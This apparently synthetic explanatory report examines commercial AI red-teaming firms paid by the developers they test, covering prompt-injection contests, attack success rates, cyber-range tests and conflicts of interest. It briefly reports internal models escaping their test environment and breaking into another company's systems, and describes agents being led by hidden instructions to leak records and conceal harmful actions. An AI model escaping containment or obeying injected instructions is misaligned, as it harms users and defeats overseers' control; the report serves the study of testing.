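# Commercial AI evaluation and red-teaming firms paid by the developers they test

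## Who tests frontier AI models, and for whom

Commercial AI evaluation and red-teaming firms test AI models for a fee. Their clients include frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. When a developer hires Gray Swan, Irregular, Haize Labs or Scale AI to test one of its models, it pays the firm that is examining its own work. Nonprofits, government institutes and the developers' own staff also test models, and the developers' staff still run most of the tests that developers report publicly.

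### The vocabulary of testing

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a typical one, the capture-the-flag challenge. Testers hide a "flag" in a computer system and give the model some software tools, and the model succeeds if it finds the flag.

Red-teaming is an attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail, so that someone can find and fix the faults. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, lists among the usual techniques a long conversation that gradually gets a model to stop refusing. Red-teamers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. If 30 attacks in 1,000 get a model to write working malware, the rate is 3%. In practice, red-teaming overlaps with evaluation.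 The AI Security Institute counts as red-teaming an exercise in which an expert starts from a broad goal such as "make a lot of money" and explores how far the model can get, which tests the model's ability at least as much as its safeguards.

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. According to Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which serves as a system card, outside groups from universities, civil society and business tested a February 2024 version for some weeks and were paid for their time. Outside groups can do pre-deployment testing, which takes place before a model's public release, only if the developer gives them access. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, reports that the British and American government institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

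Assurance is testing meant to let outsiders rely on a claim. For example, an insurer about to cover a developer's product wants to know that the advertised safeguards exist. Testing can also be for the client's own benefit, giving its engineers a list of vulnerabilities to fix. One exercise can serve both purposes, but an engineer can use a partial list, while an insurer needs to know what the testers did not try and whether anyone left out a bad result.

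No one can yet give much assurance that a frontier AI system is safe. The AI Security Institute judged the science too immature for an outside test to certify a system as safe. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out four levels of assurance, from audits that rely heavily on what the company tells the auditor to audits that could rule out serious deception by the company. They placed the best current practice at the lowest level and considered the upper two not yet feasible.

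### Four kinds of tester

Access is easiest for the developer's own employees, who already have the model and the training records and work near the people who built it. But they are judging their employer's product, and *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) treats that conflict of interest as one of the main problems in deciding who should write the tests.

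An evaluation firm needs a fee, access to the model, and enough information to target its attacks. For adversarial work, the Frontier Model Forum suggests giving testers a model with realistic safeguards, notes on known weaknesses so that they do not rediscover them, and a clear statement of which content the developer forbids. Scale AI's February 2025 announcement, *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, shows how a firm can act as an intermediary between developers and a government. Developers of any size could have Scale test a model once, using methods it had developed with the US AI Safety Institute, and then choose whether to share the results with the institute and its counterparts abroad. Scale also presented the testing as a way for developers to improve performance before release, which is closer to a service for the client than to assurance.

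Most of the best-known independent evaluators are nonprofits, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but they still need support from developers. Donations fund METR's (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) work, and developers give it model access and free tokens, the units in which they meter and bill model use. These tokens are in-kind support, since METR would otherwise have to buy them. Nonprofits can also take company money. Epoch AI's *support us* page says it offers paid partnerships at prices that match or exceed those of industry consultants, spends the profits mainly on its public research, and promises to disclose industry sponsorship.

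Government institutes are publicly funded, so they don't need to charge developers a fee. They can also use secret intelligence that a private tester would struggle to obtain, such as how a hostile group might carry out a biological attack. Like other testers, they have mostly relied on developers' consent for access to models before release. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), lists independent researchers as another group with its own interests. Much of these researchers' work uses products that anyone can buy.

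Evaluators' access to models and developers varies widely. At the least, a tester sends questions over the internet to an unreleased version of the model and reads the answers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluations have taken roughly this form, sometimes with a version of the model stripped of its refusals. At the most, an evaluator works in the developer's offices with the access of an employee, reads internal logs and interviews staff. The Frontier Model Forum wants testers to have only the minimum information necessary, to protect trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues want the evaluator to get whatever it asks for unless the developer can give a specific reason to refuse. Much of the disagreement is about which risks to test for. A remote test can show that a model knows how to break into a server, but it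 can't show whether the developer would notice its own copy of the model doing so.

The developer also decides how much time the tester gets. The AI Security Institute sorts its tests into three tiers. Automated tests take one to two weeks from start to report. The standard tier includes some manual work, and the tests alone take one to two weeks. The elevated tier involves full expert red-teaming and can take several weeks. The institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. A developer that hands over a model a few days before launch therefore limits what the tester can responsibly conclude, whatever the contract allows it to write. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) notes that such short deadlines are a known grievance, as are limits on what developers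 tell evaluators about their models.

### How much of the testing comes from outside

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, provides the best available count. It lists every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models and matches each one to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, developers ran 68% internally.

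The remaining 166 or so came from outside, a little over two per system card on average. The same outside evaluators appear on several developers' cards, and some developers help to fund evaluators of their own models. Funding for the outside evaluators comes from a small, recurring set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The researchers found this funding network significantly more concentrated than a chance allocation would produce.

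A developer's fee is one of several forms of dependence. An evaluator that takes no company money may still rely on a handful of donors, and could be in trouble if one of them loses interest. But a foundation has no model awaiting release, so its stake in any single finding is presumably smaller than the developer's.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* covers what evaluators and funders disclose, and developers write their own system cards. If a developer pays a firm for a confidential test and never cites it, the test is not among the 519. The true outside share of all testing could therefore be higher than 32%, or lower, since developers surely also run internal tests that they don't publish. The count also gives a quick automated test the same weight as a month of red-teaming by experts.

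It can be hard to say who is behind an evaluation. When the British and American government institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, their tests included task sets built by others, among them Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark written by academics, and tasks from the nonprofit METR. Open Philanthropy, a private foundation, cites these as examples of work it helped to fund through its grant programme. Thurnherr and colleagues write that the line between developing an evaluation and conducting it is sometimes blurred.

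The balance may differ for other subjects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, a study from the same conference, compares 186 release reports by developers with 248 outside sources on matters such as bias, privacy, labour and environmental impact. Developers' reporting on these matters was sparse and often superficial, and on some topics it was declining. The 68% figure covers only the evaluations that developers choose to put in system cards, so it does not measure their share of all scrutiny of AI.

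### What developers use outsiders for

The Frontier Model Forum, in its 2025 report on third-party assessments, sorts the purposes of outside testing into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means that an outsider checks work the developer has already done. The assessor may rerun the developer's tests, perhaps only those whose results fell close to a danger threshold. It may check whether a test measures the right thing. For example, a quiz on pathogens might measure general knowledge of microbiology but be a poor measure of the ability to make a weapon. Or the assessor may look for gaps in the argument that the test results show a model is safe, such as the assumption that a danger does not exist because nobody found it.

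When the goal is robustness, the assessor uses its own methods. The Forum cites METR, which tests autonomous research ability, and Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model is scheming against its overseers. Red-teaming of safeguards also falls into this category. An answer is more credible if two teams reach it by different methods, and if they disagree, the developer learns this before release.

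Supplementation provides extra staff and specialist knowledge. A developer without enough biologists or professional hackers hires some from outside to design tests for its internal use. The Forum says this work does not typically involve examining the developer's own assessment.

In all three cases, a developer can truthfully say that a third party tested its model, but the cases support very different conclusions. A firm that supplied extra hackers for a fortnight has not checked whether the developer's safety case is sound. The Forum's members are the clients in these transactions, so the scheme starts from what a developer might want to buy. The report explicitly excludes broader auditing and legal compliance checks. Assurance for outsiders, as Brundage and colleagues understand it, would be closest to confirmation, but with much deeper access and public conclusions.

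At a workshop written up by Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, an OpenAI staff member distinguished three kinds of outside evaluation: red-teaming by a network of outside experts, assessments by specialists including government institutes, and support for independent research. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a survey of April 2026, found that outside evaluation is increasingly common but that there is little consensus on protocols, scope, or how evaluators should disclose results.

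### From GPT-4 to embedded evaluators

In the first half of 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release. The British institute began to build its testing team that November. Outside testing before release then seemed to stall. In 2024 a critic who tracked developers' safety promises complained that METR appeared to have had no special access since Claude 2, and that there was only one publicly known recent case of a developer sharing an unreleased model with an outside evaluator, a minimal arrangement between Google DeepMind and the British institute. The critic slightly overstated the problem, having at first overlooked the paid testers of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The critic also set much outside red-teaming apart, reasoning that a few experts who each spend ten hours probing a model cannot replace a team with test suites that took something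 like 10,000 hours to build.

Koivula and Tlaie's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that several developers pledged at the 2024 Seoul summit to support outside red-teaming and evaluation. The joint British and American tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 followed. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's public models, for which each had relaxed some safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. By 2026, the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all provided for outside evaluation, but with escape clauses such as "as appropriate" and "when available and feasible", which Charnock and colleagues quote. In July 2026, an international network of government institutes completed its first guidance on best practice for third-party evaluators, according to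 the AI Security Institute (2026).

Outsiders also began to work inside the companies. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after internal models there had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved. Charnock and colleagues describe both visits as valuable but narrow. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and at the end of the month six technology companies signed a White House document voluntarily pledging to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators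 test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Commercial interest also grew, and Anthropic joined with the consulting company Accenture to set up a full evaluation practice, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

None of these promises settled the question of payment. In a CNBC interview about the evaluators, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asked, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" Koivula and Tlaie think the answer can decide whether an assessment deserves trust, because many assessors are small and can come to depend on the companies they judge. Kalkar and colleagues give some reason to think that the fee is only part of the problem. They say the developer controls the terms whether it invites an evaluator in or pays for one, and an invited evaluator can also face limits on what it may report.

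Most of the evidence that would separate the effect of payment from the effect of a developer's control over access is not public. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Readers can seldom tell from what is published whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding. Who pays matters only if the fee changes what a tester looks for, finds or publishes, beyond the influence a developer already has over anyone who needs its permission to test.

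## What the firms sell, how the tests work and what they cost

Evaluation firms sell several kinds of test. A developer can enter its model in a public contest where strangers attack it for prize money, or use a program that attacks it automatically. It can also have experts write difficult prompts and judge the answers, or have the model try to break into a simulated computer network. The client gets a set of scores, usually with a record of what went wrong. The scores are hard to compare, mainly because a tester who makes a hundred attempts will find more failures than a tester who makes one.

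### Public contests and automated attackers

Gray Swan, a company that grew out of a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, runs the Arena, a website where people compete to make AI models break their rules. More than 15,000 people take part, according to *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026). A developer that wants its model in a contest gives Gray Swan access, sometimes before release, and may contribute to the prizes. Gray Swan hides the models' names, and contestants attack through a web page that quickly shows whether they have succeeded. The developer gets a comparison with its competitors' models and examples of successful attacks, which its engineers can use to build new tests and safeguards. Clients can also commission a contest on the risks that worry them most.

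Gray Swan also sells an automated attacker called Shade, a language model that it trains on strategies from the Arena. The company describes the service in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, a sales page for developers. Gray Swan adapts the attacker to the client's policies on forbidden content, and Shade then works through hundreds of categories of harm, trying many variations of each. The client learns how much effort it takes to get forbidden behaviour out of the model, and can compare that figure across model versions, safeguard settings and rival models. The program can run again after every change, so it suits a developer that is still fixing faults.

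Gray Swan picks experts for its private human red-teaming from among the Arena's top performers. The client receives reproducible transcripts, an assessment of how severe each failure is, and the raw record of attempts. On its sales page, Gray Swan promises findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card" (a model card is much the same as a system card). It therefore offers the same exercise as help for the client's engineers and as evidence for outsiders, although only the client gets the full record.

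Gray Swan has given contestants two accounts of how it uses their attacks. In *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, the rules of a 2025 contest, it said it did not train its defences on their submissions. Link's announcement a year later says the company uses attacks from the Arena to train the models behind both Shade and Cygnal, a product that blocks attacks. Gray Swan may have changed its practice in between or made an exception for that contest.

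Haize Labs also sells automated red-teaming, which it calls "haizing". Haizing seems to be a form of fuzzing, an old software security technique in which one program feeds another a huge variety of inputs until something breaks. The client would get the inputs that caused failures. There is little public information about the company. Signalbase's *Haize Labs Closes $12.5M Seed Round for AI Trust & Safety*, a notice on a site that sells company data, describes stress-testing across many industries. A listing on PamPam, apparently in the company's own words, says Haize builds custom fuzzing and oversight agents and claims OpenAI and Anthropic as customers, alongside banks, insurers and an airline. Neither source shows whether Haize tests the developers' unreleased models or some product built on them.

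### The 2025 agent red-teaming competition

The best-documented test of this kind ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, when Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute invited the public to attack 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and results. Each model worked as an agent, meaning it had tools for taking actions such as looking up a record or buying something, though here the tools were simulated. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each of which gave the agent a job and some rules, and gave the attackers one specific violation to bring about. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk with the records of 100 patients, and the attacker had to get it to reveal someone else's record.

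Contestants could talk to the agent directly or use an indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in something the agent reads while working, such as an email or a log file. New scenarios were released in four weekly waves. Contestants had to write every attack by hand, without automated tools, and could be disqualified for trying to identify the models.

An automated judge ruled on each submission immediately, and contestants who disagreed could appeal to staff of the British institute. The US AI Safety Institute served as co-judge. This protected against favouritism, because the people settling disputes worked for governments and had no clients among the models' developers. The British institute was also the main sponsor. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers co-sponsored the contest, according to Gray Swan (2025), which did not say how much each gave.

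Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which roughly 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed at least once in every scenario. The attack success rate ranged from 1.47% for the version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet that reasons before it answers to 6.49% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Anthropic's models had four of the five lowest rates. Zou and colleagues found only a weak relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, so a developer could not assume that its next, more capable model would be safer.

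Zou and colleagues report an average success rate of 27.1% for indirect attacks, which use hidden instructions, and 5.7% for direct requests. Those averages must be calculated differently from the figures on the public leaderboard, where the worst model had a rate of 6.49%.

Gray Swan named 15 of the 22 models and withheld the names of the other seven "upon lab request". The seven had rates between 2.99% and 4.64%, so none was the best or the worst. The contest included models from eight developers, but the 15 named models came from only six. Google DeepMind and Amazon are missing, so all of their entries must have been among the seven. Several of the models were unreleased at the time, which could explain why a name was withheld, but Gray Swan gave no reason beyond the request. Zou and colleagues do name three of Google's Gemini models when they report how widely one attack worked.

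The leaderboard showed how often a model had failed (3.79% of the time for "Model Pollux"), but the co-sponsoring developers also received the full set of attacks and could study exactly how every model had failed.

Gray Swan ran a follow-up late in 2025 that covered only indirect prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 named models. To succeed, an attack now usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

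Developers did more than sponsor this contest. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped to design the scenarios, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper. A developer that helps to design a test could steer it towards what its model already handles well. The results don't obviously show this, since Amazon's Nova models were among the more vulnerable, but nobody could rule it out from the published figures.

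Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The British institute and CAISI, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, received the full set of attacks. CAISI says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it contributed to the method of analysis and will use the data to improve its own measurements.

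The contests have since become a regular service. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists five further rounds of the prompt-injection contest between January and August 2026. Reflection used the contest to test Beam and was co-sponsoring another, with Beam among the targets. In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

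### Why the number of attempts matters

An attack success rate describes the average attempt, but an attacker can make many. Suppose that each attempt on a model has a probability p of succeeding, regardless of how the other attempts turn out. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

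If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

One tester could correctly report that attacks on this model succeed 1% of the time, and another that a persistent attacker succeeds 63% of the time. The larger figure is more useful for judging the risk from a determined criminal who can automate repeated attempts, while the smaller one may be enough for judging how often a casual user will get something forbidden.

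Both conventions are in use, sometimes by the same firm. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of results on 17 sets of tests, gives the chance of defeating a model's chemical and biological safeguards "within one attempt". For prompt injection, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* quotes the tracker's results within 15 attacks, which range from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If the attacks were independent, 94.3% within 15 attacks would correspond to about 17% per attack. On the same assumption, the tracker's one-attempt rate of 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon on biological safeguards would correspond to about 62% within 15 attempts.

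These conversions are rough because real attempts are not independent. They understate the danger when attackers improve with practice. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had first worked against, at least half worked again, so an attacker who has found one good attack no longer faces odds of one in a hundred. They overstate the danger when a model's weaknesses are concentrated in a few scenarios. If a model always fails in one scenario out of 100 and never fails in the rest, its average failure rate is 1%, and repeating every attack a thousand times won't raise the share of scenarios in which it fails.

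Measurements with strong attacks show that the success rate rises steeply with the number of attempts. After the 2025 contest, Zou and colleagues picked 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attack per scenario, and most did so in close to 100% with ten.

A single paper gives three very different figures for how vulnerable Claude Opus 4.5 is to attack, and a developer could truthfully put any of them in a system card. In the prompt-injection contest, 0.5% of attempts on the model succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues later tried a collection of attacks that had each beaten at least one of the models, and 2.5% of them worked on Opus 4.5. Attackers got through at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35%.

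The attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 8.5% in the contest to 45% on the collected attacks, because the collection left out all the failed attempts. Gemini had been the weakest model in the contest by a wide margin, but Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier both did worse on the collected attacks.

An attack's success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Contestants could try an attack on a model, look at the reply, and submit it for judging only if it looked promising. They made 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions, and 8,648 of the submissions succeeded. The success rate was therefore 3.2% per attempt, or 12.8% per submission.

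Model settings also affect the results. Dziemian and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models so that those without the feature would not be at a disadvantage. Moonshot's Kimi K2 was the only model they tested both ways on the collected attacks. It failed 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without. A customer who leaves reasoning on may have a somewhat safer product than the test suggests.

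A crowd's results also depend on who is in it. Dziemian and colleagues found several attack templates that worked on many models after small changes, including one that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Four of the five templates each had examples from only one person. If those four people had not taken part, the same models would probably have looked safer.

Unlike most criminals, contestants in the prompt-injection contest could see the whole conversation before they wrote the attack, and they knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-step attacks and warn against reading them as the frequency of attacks in real life. But they did not test attacks over several exchanges, in which the attacker can adapt to the agent's replies.

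A finding of zero successful attacks needs the most careful interpretation. If a team makes 300 independent attempts and all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, since a model with that rate would withstand all 300 roughly one time in 20. The finding therefore means little without the number of attempts, which often depends on the budget. Even if the tester is honest, a client that buys two days of testing is likely to see fewer successful attacks reported than one that buys two months.

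### Expert tests and private leaderboards

Scale AI is best known for supplying the data that developers use to train models. Its testing arm, the Safety, Evaluation and Alignment Lab (SEAL), was set up in 2023 and ranks models on public leaderboards. Scale keeps the test questions private because questions published online tend to end up in training data, and a model trained on them can score well without having the ability being tested.

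The leaderboards began with four tests of ordinary skills such as coding and school mathematics, and 11 models from five developers. *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*, an account of the launch, says that developers who wanted a ranking could contact Scale. A developer provides access to a model and gets a public score next to its rivals' scores. Keeping the questions private stops developers from cheating, but it also means that nobody outside Scale can check whether the questions are fair.

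Scale's SEAL released 15 new benchmarks and published more than 450 evaluations of about 50 models in 2025, according to Liu (2025) in *Introducing the 2025 SEAL Models of the Year Awards*. In March 2026 Scale made SEAL part of a wider research group. Liu (2026), in *Introducing Scale Labs*, says that leading developers cite Scale's benchmarks in their system cards. Some of Scale's rankings have little to do with safety. One of them, SEAL Showdown, relies on votes from unpaid users in more than 100 countries, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025).

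Scale also does red-teaming with experts. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) explains the company's method. The testers first agree on what counts as a violation, because the same code can protect a network or break into one, and most people who ask a model for help with security are defenders. They then score the request and the reply separately. A harmless answer to a harmless request is fine, a working tool in reply to a malicious request is a serious failure, and refusing a legitimate request is also a failure. For harder cases, they run the model as a coding agent, which writes and runs programs, and have cybersecurity specialists judge whether what it built is dangerous.

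On 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse, the leading open-weight model produced a violation 44% of the time. Every closed model from a frontier developer stayed below 16%, and the two best stayed below 1%. A gap that large would probably remain even if many borderline cases were judged differently, but smaller gaps might disappear depending on how the testers defined a violation. If the client helps write that definition, it has some influence over the violation rate before testing begins.

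### Simulated networks

Irregular, an Israeli firm formerly called Pattern Labs, tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have hired it, according to The Information. The developer gives Irregular access to a model that may still be in development. Irregular builds an imitation of a real computer system, closed off from the internet, and tells the model to attack a target inside it.

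A New York Times report carried by The Indian Express describes two ways that Irregular scores models. In some tests the model can break into its target, and its score depends on how effectively it does so. In others the task is impossible, and the testers score the techniques the model tries. An impossible task can show more than a pass or a fail would, because testers can distinguish a model that makes a lot of progress on a problem from one that never identifies it. The work takes days or weeks. Irregular then uses the scores to judge how useful the model would be to a hacker and recommends safeguards.

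Irregular's tests cover skills such as getting past antivirus software and infiltrating systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025). The firm has also written a scoring framework called SOLVE, which Anthropic used to assess the cyber risks of Claude 4 and which the British government also uses. Wider use of one firm's framework makes models easier to compare, but any flaw in the framework carries over to the assessments that rely on it.

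The closed network is the difficult part to build because it has to be realistic enough to draw out what the model can do, yet isolated from real systems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that a faulty configuration had let models reach the internet during Irregular's tests.

A cyber test of this kind measures ability, so a developer whose model scores high may have to add safeguards or delay a release. As in red-teaming, the number of attempts matters, because a model that breaks into the target once in 20 runs will usually look harmless in a test of only three. Poor tools and unclear instructions also lower the score, so a half-hearted test, like half-hearted red-teaming, makes the model look safer than it is.

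### Biology

A developer needs to know whether its model could give dangerous help with biological weapons and whether its safeguards would stop it. Gray Swan's tracker tests the safeguards by running attacks against 54 models to seek such help, and it reports how often a single attempt succeeds. That figure does not show whether the help would have been useful.

Some developers hire outside biologists, including from consultancies, to judge how much a model's help would matter to a would-be attacker. Broadly, the biologists write problems that an attacker would have to solve, then assess whether the model's answers would make a practical difference. The developer receives the marked answers and the biologists' assessment. Little about this work is public, and some of the secrecy is justified because a detailed account of which answers were useful would itself be dangerous. But outsiders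 cannot check the work and have to rely on the developer's summary.

### Prices and the size of the market

Neither the firms nor their clients publish contract prices or disclose whether developers usually pay by the model, by the week or by annual subscription. Gray Swan, for example, lists six services on its sales page for developers but gives no prices. The form of payment could matter as much as the amount, because a firm paid by annual subscription risks losing the client at each renewal.

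The only cost Gray Swan discloses is prize money. The 2025 agent contest paid out $171,800, or under ten cents per attempt and about $2.80 per successful attack. Half of the money went to the contestants who broke the most models in the most scenarios. Other prizes went to the first person to break a model in every scenario of a wave, to first-time winners, and to people who found a model refusing a harmless request. In all, 161 contestants won prizes, and the highest earner in the top ten won $9,262. The prompt-injection contest had a pool of $40,000, or about $4.60 per successful attack.

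This is low pay for skilled work, which helps to explain why developers like the format. But the cost of a contest also includes the platform, Gray Swan's staff and running the models. Any fees that sponsors pay Gray Swan for these are secret.

The firms' fundraising gives a better idea of their size. Gray Swan raised $40 million in May 2026 in a round led by the venture capital firms Wing and Madrona. Link counts more than 20 customers, including ordinary companies and frontier developers, and says that 11 recent system cards cite the firm. Madrona's *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Google DeepMind as users. Madrona also claims that Gray Swan's annual recurring revenue grew more than tenfold in two quarters, but it doesn't give the starting figure, so revenue may still be small. As an investor, Madrona also has an incentive to make the firm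 look good. Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, sits on OpenAI's board.

Irregular announced an $80 million round in September 2025, led by Sequoia and Redpoint Ventures. Globes, citing CNBC, put its valuation at $450 million at the time. A year later the company was seeking money at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026), even though the test failures had become public. In the summer of 2026 it was testing models for at least four of the largest AI developers with a staff of about 35, according to the data company PitchBook, or roughly 45, according to the New York Times report.

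Haize Labs is much smaller. Signalbase reports a seed round of $12.5 million, and the $13 million in the PamPam listing is probably the same funding rounded up. Both sources are weak, and neither gives the company's headcount, its revenue or how much of its work still comes from frontier developers.

Scale AI is far larger than the other three, but testing is a side business. After Meta invested $14.3 billion in the company in 2025, Scale lost notable customers and announced job cuts, according to a news report excerpted by OODA Loop. Scale responds that its training-data business grew strongly in 2025, did best in the second half and is now profitable. No public figures show what its evaluation lab earns or whether the lab is profitable.

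The amount invested in these firms reflects investors' hopes for AI security in general more than what developers pay for tests. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and Gray Swan raised its $40 million largely to sell protection to the many other companies that use AI. The less of its income a firm gets from a developer, the less it would suffer from offending that developer. A firm with 20 customers might get most of its income from two developers or hardly any from them, and an outsider can't tell which without seeing its contracts or accounts.

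## Owners, directors and other products that tie a testing firm to a developer

A testing firm can depend on a developer in ways other than being paid for tests. The developer may own part of the firm or buy it outright. One person may hold a senior post at both. The firm may sell products that fix the faults it finds, or have another contract with the developer worth far more than any test. These ties can outlast a single contract, and they are easy to miss because a developer can name an outside tester in a system card without saying who owns the firm or what else it sells.

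### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake. This valued Scale at $29 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. CNBC's *Scale AI’s life after Meta deal has been rocky* (2025) described the deal as mainly a way for Meta to hire Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Wang left to lead Meta's new superintelligence lab and took about ten employees with him, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026).

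Meta's stake in Scale carries no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), but Meta is also tied to Scale through Wang. In July 2026, a year after he went to work for Meta, Scale AI (2026) named him as chairman of its board. Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal* reported, citing one unnamed source, that Meta would transfer its voting rights to Wang, who had not had voting control before. If that is right, Scale can truthfully say that Meta has no voting power even though a Meta executive controls the company.

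Meta is also a customer of Scale, and probably its largest. Forbes reported that Meta had promised to spend at least $450 million a year on Scale's AI products for five years, or over half of Meta's annual AI spending if that was less, according to a summary by TipRanks. This report also relies on one unnamed source. Scale told Forbes that its 2025 revenue was just under $1 billion, so $450 million would be nearly half of that.

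Several of Meta's rivals pulled back from Scale. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's finance chief at first signalled that the company would keep working with Scale, but within days OpenAI was phasing the work out. Fortune also cited a Reuters report that Google planned to leave. An earlier Fortune report (2025) included Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI among the companies pulling back. It also mentioned claims that OpenAI had started cutting back months before Meta's investment, so the investment may not explain OpenAI's departure. In November 2025 Scale's finance chief told CNBC that it still worked with "all the major AI labs and tech companies", but he wouldn't name any. At the time, Scale's website listed Meta as a client, but not OpenAI, Google or xAI.

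Meta's rivals worried mainly that Meta might learn their secrets through Scale, because a company that supplies training data can see what a developer is trying to teach its next model. Scale's *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (Lennon and Levinson, 2025) promised that Meta would get no access to Scale's internal systems or to customers' confidential information. Jason Droege, Scale's interim chief executive, said that Meta had no "preferential access" to anything, according to the South China Morning Post's *Scale AI CEO stresses start-up’s independence after Meta deal* (2025). He also said that the board couldn't see data about specific customers, as Bizz Buzz's *Scale AI Stands Firm* reported.

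These promises barely address favouritism. When Scale ranks a Meta model against a rival's, it is ranking its largest shareholder's product. The rival would want to know who at Scale can overrule a score and whether Scale's private test questions could reach Meta. The promise about internal systems should cover the test questions, but Droege's assurance about the board covers only customer data, which doesn't include them.

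Scale's evaluation lab has continued to operate under its new owner. Scale AI names Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro among its widely used benchmarks, but it doesn't say how many of the lab's 2025 evaluations came after the deal. The company expects to make its money from training data and applications, not testing. It described those two as its core businesses when it announced in July 2026 that Francis deSouza would take over as chief executive. The applications business is on track to overtake the data business within 18 months, according to The Next Web's *Scale AI hired a cloud salesman as CEO*.

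Reporters covering the deal have written about leaks and lost customers, but none has alleged that Meta's stake changed a score. Outsiders could look for such an effect by comparing how Meta's models rank on Scale's leaderboards and on other groups' tests, before and after June 2025. A gap between the rankings would be weak evidence, though, because Scale's questions differ from those in other tests and outsiders can't inspect them.

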